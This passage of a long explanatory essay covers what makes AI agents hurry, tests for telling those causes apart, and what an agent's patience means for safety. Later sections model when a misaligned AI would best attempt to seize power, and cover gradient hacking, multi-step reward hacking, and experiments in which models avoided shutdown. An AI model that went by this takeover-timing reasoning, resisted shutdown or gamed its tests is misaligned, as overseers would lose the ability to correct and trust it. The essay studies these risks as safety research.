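The last two explanations seem contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't exclude them by preferring simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. A program for a planner that ignores the reward needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A program that reverses both the reward and the planner is about as long as the original. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether an agent wants something or wants its opposite.

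They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be longer than these contrived ones, because it would have to include the person's mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

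This part of the argument is a conjecture about people and may not apply to a simple artificial agent. Agent A has a short description, "maximises reward with γ = 0.95", but the contrived explanations would be about as short, so simplicity would not identify the right one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People routinely make such assumptions when they judge that a friend wanted to save money but gave in to temptation. Agent C's behaviour alone cannot show whether it prefers early rewards or wants the larger reward and fails to pursue it.

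### What other information can restore

Observing an agent in more than one environment can remove some of the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine an agent's rewards, apart from a constant, if its actions have sufficiently different effects in each. For example, the two explanations of Agent A lead to different predictions if the later prize arrives after one step. If the agent values the prize itself at 12, waiting is worth 11.4 and it should usually wait. If it values the act of choosing to wait at 9.3, it should still usually take the 10.

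This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that more environments need not help. The calculation for Agent A assumes that the observer knows how the agent's planner turns rewards into choices. If the planner is unknown, it could contain a separate rule for each environment.

Different kinds of outside knowledge help identify different unknowns. Rawat and Rust report that observing experts who plan over different horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. If the reward is known, behaviour can reveal beliefs. Researchers studying professional tennis players assumed that a server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. They could then infer how the players thought each serve direction affected their chances, using the directions the players chose and some assumptions about the form of their beliefs.

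An observer can also make some predictions without identifying the agent's preferences. Rawat and Rust note that researchers can predict the effects of certain changes even when several combinations of rewards, beliefs and discount factors fit the data. An operator can predict whether any of the three agents will take the 10 next time, under the same conditions, without knowing the cause.

Developers of AI agents have an advantage over most economists here. Rawat explains that economists often have to work with data from people's ordinary choices, while reinforcement learning researchers control the simulator and can vary it. Developers can run the same agent many times and change one feature of its situation at a time, for example by removing the risk that Agent B faces.

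They may also know from the training records that Agent A's developers used a discount factor of 0.95 and that Agent C's used none. Discounting would then be a likely cause of Agent A's haste, but not a certain one, because a trained agent does not always inherit its training horizon. For Agent C's haste, the developers could rule out a discount factor in training. If they also found no penalty on steps or length and no bias in the loss, they would still have to find out whether the agent had learned a habit or held a mistaken belief about the reward.

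## Tests that separate the possible causes of urgency

Developers can find out why an agent hurries by changing one feature of its situation or training at a time. Agents A, B and C all take 10 now instead of 12 after five steps: A because it discounts, B because it might lose the later reward, and C out of habit. Two more agents cover the remaining possibilities:

- Agent D does not discount and faces no risk, but it wrongly believes that its run will end after three steps. In fact it has fifty.
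- Agent E faces no risk, and its training put no cost on time. It nevertheless acquired a general preference for sooner rewards, as strong as Agent A's discounting.

Agents C and E both have an emergent time preference, but C's applies only to a familiar kind of choice. The table shows what each agent should do after each of four changes. In the fee test, a reward of 10 will arrive after five steps, and the agent can pay to receive it immediately.

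| Cause of haste | Guarantee the later reward | Correct the belief about time left | Offer speed for a fee | Retrain without a cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of time in training (A) | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Pays up to 2.26 | Waits for 12 |
| Instrumental urgency (B) | Waits for 12 | Takes 10 | Pays nothing | Takes 10 |
| Mistaken belief (D) | Takes 10 | Waits for 12 | Pays nothing | Takes 10 |
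| Emergent time preference, general (E) | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Pays up to 2.26 | Takes 10 |
| Emergent time preference, habit (C) | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Pays nothing | Takes 10 |

No two agents have the same row of results, so the four tests together can identify the cause. Before running them, developers need to know how much haste to expect.

### Step 1: Calculate how much haste to expect

The training objective and the assigned task may already call for some haste, so only haste beyond that needs another explanation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, Agent A should pass up a reward of 10 now only if waiting five steps would bring at least 10/0.95⁵, or about 12.92. Its training therefore rewarded taking 10 now over 12 five steps later.

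If the agent refused to wait for anything less than 15, its choices would imply a discount rate of ln(15/10)/5, or about 8.1% a step. The discount factor accounts for 5.1 percentage points of this, leaving 3 unexplained.

The same calculation applies to the payments agent, whose repair is 80% likely to be correct now and 95% likely to be correct after twenty steps of testing. If its developers used γ = 0.995, testing first has a value of 0.86 and submitting at once has a value of 0.80, so discounting would not explain why this agent skips the tests.

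This calculation can mislead if the developers leave something out of it. A loss that divides by length can favour short answers even when γ is 1, and a faulty program that is losing payments every minute may justify a quick repair. The calculation also gives the best policy under the objective, and training may not have reached that policy. It can show that a cause would be enough to explain the haste, but not that it is the actual cause.

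### Step 2: Remove the reason to hurry

If the developers guarantee the later reward, Agent B values it at the full 12 and waits. Agent A still values it at 9.3, so it takes the 10. Agent D also takes the 10, because it expects to stop at step three and the later reward comes at step five.

An agent can have an instrumental reason to hurry even when its work is guaranteed against loss. If the payments agent can start another paid job after submitting, delay has an opportunity cost. To remove both reasons, the developers would have to back up the work and end the run at a fixed time with no other jobs available.

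Agent B may also doubt the guarantee. The developers could let it collect several delayed rewards earlier in the same run, so it has some evidence that they arrive. Changing the environment may be more effective than changing the description. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested when language-model agents break a rule because doing so is useful. Making the rule-breaking shortcut more useful for the task had more effect than raising the stakes or telling the agent that its existence was threatened.

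#### The final-round test in Beyond Mimicry

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tried to remove an instrumental reason from a different kind of choice. They asked eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 for that many points. In five categories, picking 3 also brought an outcome the model might want to avoid, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power. In a sixth, picking 2 earned free time. They varied the intensity of the outcome from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

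A model might avoid shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from earning points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers added a sentence saying that this was the final round. If the aversion was instrumental in this way, the added sentence should have weakened it.

The results were mixed:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the 3 points less often in the final round, the opposite of the prediction.
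- GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power but more averse to human oversight.
- GPT-5's response to restrictions on its capabilities was no longer statistically significant.

Mikaelson and colleagues interpret the GPT-5 result as partial support for an instrumental motive. The result is weak evidence, because the estimated effect of intensity only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16. The final-round version also had 10 answers per level instead of 50, which could explain the loss of significance.

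The comparison's baseline is also flawed because the original prompt never mentioned later rounds, so a model could have treated the game as a single choice in both versions. A better test would state the number of remaining rounds in each version.

Most of the models did not make consistent trade-offs. Of the 48 combinations of model and category, 26 showed no trade-off. The share that showed coherent preferences is 8.3% in the paper's introduction but 10.4% (5 of 48) in its abstract. The lower figure matches the four combinations in which the model switched sharply at some intensity, and leaves out the one in which it changed gradually.

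Even the gradual case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions, is hard to interpret because the prompt for that category described the 0-to-10 scale in terms of shutdown time. If a model has no stable trade-off, a change in its answers after the researchers remove a reason may be noise.

### Step 3: Correct the agent's belief about time

Agent D should wait once it learns it has fifty steps left. Agent B should still take the 10, because more time does not make the later reward safer. If the payments agent overestimates how long its tests will take, the developers can show it how long earlier runs took.

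The test works best if only the information changes. Cognition came close to this when it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a larger context window but capped its use at the old limit. The model then stopped taking shortcuts.

New information can change an agent's behaviour without correcting a belief. The countdown in the negotiation experiment led to more deals, but Sehgal and colleagues caution that this alone does not show that the agents had lost track of time. The countdown could also have drawn attention to the deadline or triggered a learned habit of closing deals. A useful control would be an equally prominent message that repeats the agent's existing estimate of the time left. If that message also changes the agent's choice, correcting its estimate did not cause the change.

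Research on shutdown provides a parallel. Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models avoided being shut down even when a user told them to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that this avoidance disappeared completely when a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next task. The behaviour looked like a preference for staying on, but the models may have misunderstood the request.

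An agent that still hurries after the correction may not have absorbed it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for a bad action: the agent misrepresents its situation, it prefers a bad outcome, or it has the relevant information but does not act on it. Just before the agent chooses, developers can ask it how many steps remain. If it answers "three", the correction failed. If it answers "fifty" and takes the 10 anyway, it either has another reason to hurry or isn't using what it knows.

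Developers who know an agent's goal can also infer its beliefs from its choices in many altered situations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem for cases where developers change one variable at a time or hide some of the agent's observations, and tell the agent what they have done. If the agent chooses nearly as well as possible every time, then in almost all environments that meet the theorem's conditions, its choices reveal an approximate model of how the relevant parts of its environment work. Because developers must already know the goal, they can't use the theorem to tell a mistaken belief from an unknown time preference.

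### Step 4: Charge for speed in an unfamiliar task

The fee test distinguishes a general preference from a habit. The developers give the agent a task it has never seen, in which a reward of 10 is guaranteed after five steps and the agent knows it has enough time. The agent can use a new command to receive the 10 immediately, minus a fee. Finishing early brings no other reward.

Agent E values the delayed reward at 10 × 0.95⁵, or about 7.74. It pays a fee of 1, which leaves it with 9, but waits when the fee is 3, because paying would leave it with 7. The developers can measure how strong the preference is by raising the fee until the agent stops paying.

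Agent C has a habit of choosing the earlier of two offers, but not of looking for a command that speeds up a payment, so it pays nothing and waits for the reward. Agents B and D also pay nothing, because the reward is safe and they have enough time. Agent A should pay like Agent E if it learned to discount rewards in general. If training taught it only a narrow habit of finishing familiar tasks quickly, it would behave like Agent C here.

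#### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists use a related test, called outcome devaluation, to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the version with rats. A rat learns an action that earns food, and the experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full. The rat should then stop performing the action if it was acting to get the food, but continue if it was acting from habit.

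In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) adapt this test to machines. They propose training an agent to earn a reward, making the reward worthless, and then observing the agent without giving it feedback, since feedback would let it learn during the test that the action is no longer worthwhile.

For the payments agent, the developers could announce that every repair will go live at 5 p.m., no matter when the agent submits it. An agent that wants the repair to go live sooner would gain nothing by submitting early, so it should run the tests. An agent that submits early out of habit would still do so. But an agent that prefers to finish its own work sooner would also submit early, so the developers still need the fee test.

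*Predictive representations* also explains how an agent can pass a devaluation test without planning, by combining stored predictions of where its actions lead with the new value of each outcome. To rule this out, researchers have to change where the actions lead as well as what the outcomes are worth. A test of haste could swap the delays, so that the option that used to give its reward immediately now gives it later.

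Language-model agents can show habit-like behaviour in such tests. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent did well at navigating a grid in which a key opened a door to the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's route, even though it was now useless.

#### Whether a fee means anything to the agent

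The fee test depends on the agent caring about what it pays with. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested whether models would give up coins to read letters on a theme they favoured. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose that theme 42% and 55% of the time before the researchers added costs and rewards, and about 25% of the time afterwards. The paper notes that it is unclear what the coins meant to the models.

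A model may also prefer an outcome without working harder to get it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) measured which outcomes a model ranked highest, then promised those outcomes for success in a writing task. A high ranking did not reliably make an outcome an effective incentive. The fee should therefore come from something that the agent's training or task made important, such as its score or its remaining steps.

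An agent that pays nothing may not know how to use the command. The developers should check this in a separate trial, in which paying clearly increases the final score.

### Step 5: Retrain with a different cost of time

Agents A and E behave alike in steps 2 to 4. Developers can distinguish them by training new copies with a different discount factor or penalty. If the discount factor caused the haste, the smallest reward worth waiting five steps for should fall from 12.92 at γ = 0.95 to 11.65 at 0.97, 10.52 at 0.99 and 10 at γ = 1. At γ = 1, the new Agent A waits for the reward of 12.

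Agents C and E never had a time penalty in training. If either agent's haste came from its training tasks or from human text, a second copy trained the same way should also take the 10. If the copy waits, the original's haste may have depended on chance differences between training runs, so the developers should train several copies of each version.

The copies must start from the same pretrained model and receive the same tasks and the same amount of training. If one copy also received new tasks in which waiting leads to better results, Agent C might learn to wait from those tasks, and the developers could wrongly conclude that the old objective had caused its habit.

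Retraining the finished agent can also give the wrong answer. If Agent A never waits, it never collects the later reward, so further training with γ = 1 gives it no evidence that waiting is better. It would stay hasty even though the old discount factor caused its haste.

In an earlier experiment that he and Scheuber describe, Schulz trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The experiment was about learned helplessness, but the same design would work for a discount factor.

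Changing γ may also fail to alter the horizon as expected. Krueger and colleagues found that learners with γ = 0 could still act for later rewards when the developers selected among them after many rounds. The developers therefore need to keep the selection process the same for every copy and include it when they calculate how much haste to expect.

### Agents with more than one cause

Testing one cause at a time can fail when an agent has two. Suppose an agent chooses between a reward of 10 now and 12 after five steps. It learned to discount with γ = 0.95 and also faces a 5% risk at each step, so it values the later reward at 12 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 7.2, and takes the 10. If the developers either remove the risk or retrain the agent without discounting, the value rises only to about 9.3, and the agent still takes the 10. After trying each change separately, the developers might wrongly conclude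 that the agent takes the 10 out of habit.

They can avoid this by measuring the smallest later reward for which the agent will wait. An example with invented numbers shows how:

| Condition | Smallest reward worth waiting five steps for | Reduction in the discount rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 15.0 | |
| Later reward guaranteed | 12.9 | 3.0 percentage points |
| Also retrained with γ = 1 | 11.0 | 3.2 percentage points |

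The original rate was 8.1% a step. The risk explains 37% of that, the training objective explains 39%, and the remaining 24%, about 1.9 percentage points, needs another explanation.

Adding up the parts works here because risk and discounting each multiply the value of the later reward. Tannira and Bettencourt recommend also varying how the reward grows, separately from the risk of losing it. A deadline can't be added to the other parts, because an agent that expects to stop after three steps will not wait five steps for a reward of any size. The developers should correct that belief before measuring anything else.

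### Measuring how far ahead an agent plans

An agent may skip its tests because it doesn't take into account anything that happens twenty steps later. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, measure this by blocking a later action and checking whether an earlier one changes. They define a link score:

score = P(earlier action) − P(earlier action when the later one is blocked)

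Suppose the payments agent creates a test database in 90% of runs, but in only 20% when it knows the tests are unavailable. The score is 0.7, which suggests it usually creates the database to run the tests. If the tests come twenty steps later, its horizon is at least twenty steps. An agent that creates databases out of habit would have a score near 0.

The method can distinguish agents that ordinarily behave the same way. In one example, two planners take an action that leads to a second one. The first planner gets a reward of 0.5 for the first action, less than the 1 it could get from a different action, but gets 2.5 for the second. The other planner gets 1.5 for each action. If the researchers block the second action, only the first planner has a reason to change its first action.

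Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also applied the method to a traffic simulator in which drivers could leave a main road for a highway at any of ten junctions. When the researchers closed the main road after the last junction, the drivers' best response was to leave at the first. But most of the change in behaviour came at the ninth, where the share staying on the main road fell by 25 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the drivers' collective behaviour was short-sighted.

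A late reaction can also mean that an agent learned of the closure late, so researchers have to check what it knew. If either of two sets of tests was enough reason for the payments agent to create the database, blocking one set might change nothing, and the score may not show the link.

### Written reasoning and internal measurements

An agent's written reasoning can suggest which test to run next. If the payments agent writes that it has only a few minutes left, the developers should correct its estimate before they consider retraining. But this reasoning may not describe the actual cause. Sofroniew and colleagues' steered model cheated without any clear sign of desperation in its reasoning.

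Editing an agent's reasoning gives stronger evidence than reading it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that changes to an agent's reasoning text could strongly redirect its actions in a grid world. Developers could replace "three steps left" with "fifty steps left" in Agent D's reasoning and let the agent continue. If Agent D then waits, its choice depends on that statement. Developers should also test an unrelated edit of similar length, since a model might change its answer after almost any interruption.

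Researchers can sometimes read a plan from a network's internal state. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used simple probes to predict where an agent would move and push boxes in a puzzle, then altered the agent's internal state to rule out certain squares. The agent formed a different plan and carried it out, even though the new plan was worse. This intervention gives much better evidence than the probes alone that the plan guides the agent's actions.

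A similar method could show whether an agent that skips its tests ever planned to run them. If the plan includes the tests until the agent reads a clock, a belief about time is a likely cause. If the plan never includes them, the developers could check whether the agent skips tests out of habit.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a related pattern in a small Qwen model. Its activations arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. At the point where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, a clear signal for one option or the other replaced this information. Yet a stated deadline often didn't affect the model's choices. Finding the right deadline inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the deadline affects what the model does, and even successful steering doesn't necessarily reveal where a preference came from.

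### Limits of behavioural tests

#### Recognising the test

A language model has been trained on text about patience experiments and may give the answer that such experiments usually produce. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal the expected result to human participants. If Agent C recognises a test of patience, it might wait for the 12 and then go back to hurrying in ordinary work.

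Schulz and Scheuber propose asking models from other developers to predict an experiment's result. They tried this on a published experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about trauma, and lower again after reading a relaxation text. Three other models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have only continued the text in a familiar way, so the experiment does not show that it was in a state resembling anxiety.

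For a state that comes from training, they suggest testing a "told copy", which is the model as it was before that training, given a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy of Agent A also takes the 10, the description alone is enough to produce the behaviour. In their review of 43 papers, none of the studies of text-trained models ruled out this kind of explanation.

Developers can make an agent less likely to recognize that it is being tested by putting the choice inside an ordinary task. For example, they can let a coding agent use ten steps of its budget to get test results faster, without asking it about patience.

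#### Dependence on wording

Small changes in a test's wording can greatly change its results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that when instructed to allow shutdown, GPT-5 avoided it in 0% of runs and Grok 4 in 72%. When researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other one, its rate fell to 2%.

Rawat reports the same sensitivity in studies that check whether language models choose as consistently as economic theory requires. The results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. He recommends using the results to diagnose a particular trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable set of preferences.

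Statistical models can separate some errors from preferences. An agent that answers at random 20% of the time will take the early reward in 10% of trials even if it always prefers to wait. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and these random errors together from fifteen kinds of choice, because no single kind can reveal every preference. The estimates depend on how the errors are assumed to occur. A model that always picks the first option is not making random errors, so researchers also have to reverse the order of the options.

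The delay before both rewards also matters, because a hyperbolic agent can reverse its preference as the rewards get closer. It may prefer 10 now to 12 in five steps, but prefer 12 in 105 steps to 10 in 100, so the result of one test should not be used to infer the other.

#### Closed models

People outside a company can guarantee an agent's rewards, correct its beliefs and charge it fees, but they usually can't retrain the company's models. They usually can't see the training objective either, so they can calculate how much haste the assigned task calls for but not how much the training called for. As the first table shows, the tests they can run don't distinguish Agent A from Agent E, so they can only report that the agent seems to have a general preference for sooner rewards.

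The model may also change between tests. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to extend their Qwen3-8B results some months later, the original provider no longer offered the version they had used. A replacement did not reproduce the earlier results, so they left it out. For the models they retested, they repeated the original conditions each time and compared only results from the same period. Without this precaution, an outside tester who corrects an agent's belief in May and compares its behaviour with a January run could mistake a model update for the effect of the correction.

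## How an agent's patience affects its safety, and what designers can choose

An agent that hurries may do its work badly. If an AI's goals conflict with its developers' goals, its patience also affects how much harm it could do, and when. Suppose an AI wants to control as many servers as possible, and its developers would shut it down if they knew. It could act against them now, wait until it is more powerful, or never act.

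### When to act and when to wait

Seeking power is useful to an agent only if its horizon is long enough for it to gain the power and then use it. If the payments agent's objective covers only events before 5 p.m. today, it has no reason to start a scheme that would give it control of the company's servers next month.

How short an agent's time horizon must be for safety depends on its abilities. An agent that could seize the servers in ten minutes might have a reason to do so even if its objective ended at 5 p.m. that day. Developers also want agents for projects that take months, and those agents will need longer horizons. But an agent can care about next year's profits without caring about the next billion years.

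An AI with a long horizon can wait. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI would have little reason to rush, because it does not age and its position could improve every year. It could behave well while people came to depend on it for electricity, finance, health care and supply chains. After decades of this, they might no longer be able to resist it.

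In *Can the AI afford to wait?*, Millwood argues that waiting could be dangerous for the AI because further training might change its goal, or its developers might deliberately correct the goal or abandon the model for a better one. The AI might therefore have to act before it is ready, so the first attempt to seize power could come from a fairly weak system that people could defeat.

Neither gives a formula, but a simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that an attempt made after t years succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly the AI gains power. The probability that its goal has survived until then is e^(−ht), where h is the hazard rate from retraining and replacement. The AI's overall chance of success is

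(1 − e^(−kt)) · e^(−ht)

By the waiting rule, the AI should wait until the proportional growth in its chance of success falls to h. That growth rate is k/(e^(kt) − 1), so the best time to act is

t = ln(1 + k/h)/k

| Gain in power, k | Hazard, h | Best time to act | Chance that the goal survives until then | Chance that the attempt then succeeds | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 0.1 per year | 2.4 years | 79% | 91% | 72% |
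| 1 per year | 1 per year | 0.7 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.05 per year | 0.01 per year | 36 years | 70% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.05 per year | 0.1 per year | 8 years | 44% | 33% | 15% |

None of these AIs has any time preference. In this model, an AI waits for decades only if it gains power slowly and its goal is very secure. Yampolskiy's scenario therefore requires developers to keep the same system, or at least the same goal, for a generation. With a hazard of 1 per year, the AI acts after about eight months, as Millwood would expect.

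Frequent retraining brings the attempt forward by about 1.7 years in the first two rows, so developers would have less time to prepare. But they would also face a weaker AI, whose overall chance of success falls from 72% to 25%.

An early attempt would not reveal its cause, because any discount rate would simply be added to h.

#### How secure a hidden goal would be

The value of h is hard to estimate. An AI that behaves well in training only to avoid correction might score equally well whatever its hidden goal, so training would not tend to change that goal. But Millwood points out that training would not tend to preserve it either, and could alter it as a side effect of other changes.

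The AI might try to protect its goal by influencing its own training (gradient hacking). If it learned to do this before it was strong enough to seize power, h would fall and it could wait. If it became strong enough first, it would still have a reason to hurry. It might also tolerate a small change in its goal in return for more power, although many small changes could add up to a large one.

Developers may also cancel a project for reasons unrelated to the AI's behaviour. Millwood guesses that this risk is smaller than the risk from training, but an AI would find it harder to avoid. The risk of cancellation therefore limits how long an AI should wait to raise its chance of success by the last few percentage points.

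The model leaves out alternatives to seizing power, such as trading with people or persuading them. In the second row, the AI succeeds only 25% of the time, so it should choose an alternative if that would get it 30% of what it wants. One commenter on Millwood's post adds that an AI's arguments could keep influencing people after its developers had deleted it, so persuasion may be less vulnerable to retraining than a secret plan.

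Another commenter doubts that the earliest dangerous systems would time their actions rationally. Some might act too soon and others wait too long. An AI could be very good at engineering but reason badly about its own future goals, because nobody had trained it for that.

### Short-sighted agents

A designer could try to remove an agent's reason for long-term schemes by making it discount the future steeply. Suppose gaining power would let the agent achieve a trillion times as much. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a delay of forty half-lives would cancel the gain. If the half-life were one minute, the agent would have no reason to give up even one minute's normal output for a scheme that took longer than forty minutes.

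This protection can fail in two ways. If the AI gives up nothing now by starting the scheme, even a tiny discounted gain makes it worthwhile. An AI could also gain power without planning far ahead. If every extra server raises its output within a minute, it will keep taking servers, and each one may help it take more.

A short-sighted agent also ignores delayed harm. The payments agent might choose a repair that works today and corrupts the accounts next week. And with a half-life of one minute, it would never run an hour of tests.

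A fixed end date would avoid some of these problems because the agent could be patient until then. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version in which the agent prefers to shut down after a set time, but warns that there may be no period both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

#### A boxed AI

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed combining a short horizon with physical isolation. Their "boxed myopic" AI communicates with an operator in a sealed room and tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. The episode ends if the operator opens the door, so anything the AI persuaded the operator to do outside would happen too late to affect its reward.

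"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" describes an AI that works with one person in a sealed room and seeks reward only within the current session, which ends if the person leaves. Under several assumptions, the paper proves that this AI would eventually have no incentive to gain power in the outside world. The proof applies to an idealised system that has learned for long enough, so it does not guarantee safety early on. The design also limits the AI to work it can do with one person in a room.

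#### Approval in place of later rewards

*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to get useful long-term behaviour from short-sighted training. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training reward for each action has two parts:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training gives an action no credit for later rewards. The agent can still learn to take steps towards a distant result, but only if they look useful to the overseer.

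The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses several actions to get a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Suppose the payments agent first writes the tests and then submits a repair, earning a reward of 1 if the repair passes. The repair passes 80% of the time if the tests are sound, and always passes if they check nothing.

In ordinary training with γ = 1, writing empty tests is worth 1 and honest tests 0.8, so the agent learns to write empty ones. With *MONA*, the later pass does not count towards the reward for writing the tests. If the overseer gives honest tests an approval of 0.7 and empty tests 0.1, the agent learns to write honest ones. Even if the overseer couldn't tell them apart and gave both 0.5, training would give the agent no reason to favour empty tests.

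The agent could still learn to write tests that merely look thorough, since they might earn immediate approval. *MONA* accepts this risk because deception within a single step is easier to address than a scheme spread over many steps. The design probably also reduces performance, because the agent will not learn a good plan that begins with a step that looks pointless to the overseer. Ordinary training could discover such a plan from its results.

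Training an agent to be short-sighted doesn't guarantee that it will be. Krueger and colleagues' learners sometimes acted for later rewards even with a discount factor of γ = 0, and a language model can also pick up long-term goals from its pretraining text. The overseer's approval might also teach the agent to pursue distant results, because it rewards the steps a far-sighted person would choose. Designers would therefore have to measure the trained agent's horizon.

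### Patient agents

Patience makes an agent more useful. It gives the payments agent a reason to run its tests, and it also lets an agent invest in better tools and avoid repairs that would cause trouble next week.

The disadvantage is that a patient agent has more to lose if someone interrupts it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves a theorem about this trade-off. He considers agents that know about their shutdown button and are powerful enough to interfere with it, and asks whether they would leave it alone because interfering uses time, energy and computing power.

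Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it can either discover 50 facts now and then be shut down, or spend this step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts on the next. He argues that a useful agent should prefer 101 facts on the next step to 50 now. If it does, and it places no value on a final step with no discoveries, it should give up the 50 facts to prevent the shutdown.

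The table gives the most facts that such an agent would give up now if it used a discount factor.

| Discount factor γ | To discover 101 facts on the next step only | To discover 101 facts on every later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 909 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 9,999 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 hardly changes the sacrifice an agent would accept to gain one more step, but it increases the sacrifice the agent would accept to keep working indefinitely elevenfold.

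#### The proof

The theorem does not assume that the agent discounts exponentially or that it wants to keep running. It assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available.
- It is indifferent between two runs if they achieve its goals to the same extent at every step and the button is pressed at the same time.
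- It can compare any two options, preferring one or being exactly indifferent between them. This is called completeness.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

We also assume that the agent is patient in a particular situation, meaning that it would accept a loss now for a large enough gain later and refuse a gain now if it led to a large enough loss later. We then compare continuing as normal with being shut down before the later step.

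1. If the agent prefers to continue, it prefers "lose a little now, gain more later" to continuing as normal, and continuing as normal to being shut down. By transitivity, it will accept a loss now to prevent the shutdown.
2. If it prefers to be shut down, it prefers shutdown to continuing as normal, and continuing as normal to "gain a little now, lose more later". It will therefore give up a gain now to cause the shutdown.
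3. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

A more patient agent accepts a larger loss now for the same later gain, so it will give up more to influence the shutdown button. The theorem covers both agents that want to be shut down and agents that want to keep running, and either kind would take the decision away from people.

Thornley considers two ways to stop an agent from interfering with its shutdown button. Designers could make the agent impatient, but the less patient it is, the less useful it can be. They could also train it to dislike interfering with the button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods that appeared in training, and a capable agent could use others, such as misleading people or copying itself. A patient agent might also interfere despite its dislike if the later gain were large enough.

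#### Objections and evidence

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. Similarly, an AI that cares about what people want could treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, and might then prefer to shut down, however patient it is.

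Thorstad directs this argument at an earlier theorem in Thornley's paper, but it also bears on the trade-off with patience. A patient agent gives more weight to the future, including any future harm the request warns about. The argument fails for an agent that doesn't care about people's wishes or about harm to them, which is the kind of agent Thornley worries about most.

Thorstad also discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár that connects patience with shutdown. They consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to states it never visited in training, and where its learned rewards make shutdown the best choice. They then swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, meaning that γ is close enough to 1, shutdown is no longer the best choice after the swap. An impatient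 agent might still shut down if the other state took many steps to reach.

If both sets of rewards are equally likely to result from training, and the agent could return to many such states, most of the possible rewards favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Trained systems apply what they have learned to similar situations, so an agent that has learned to respect shutdown requests would probably respect a new one.

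Experiments on current models do not settle the question. In Schlatter and colleagues' study, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. They still had mathematics problems to solve, so they may only have been trying to complete the task.

In the Google DeepMind follow-up, three models stopped avoiding shutdown when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them. A patient agent that wanted to protect its own future should have resisted more strongly. But neither study varied how patient the models were, so neither tests the theorem directly.

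### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

The theorem also need not apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete. Thornley and colleagues propose training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Among runs that end at step 100, the agent prefers those with better results. It has no preference between a run that ends at step 100 and one that ends at step 200, even if it achieves much more in the longer one.

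Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them. Outside simple training tasks, an action usually changes the probabilities of different run lengths, so lacking a preference between lengths does not mean that the agent would choose randomly when someone tries to shut it down. They argue that under further plausible conditions the agent would have a property they call neutrality, meaning it would never accept worse results at every possible length just to make some lengths more likely.

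A neutral agent would act much like a person who was certain that nothing they did could affect when they would die. It could make good use of whatever time it had, but would not spend any of it trying to get more.

#### The reward

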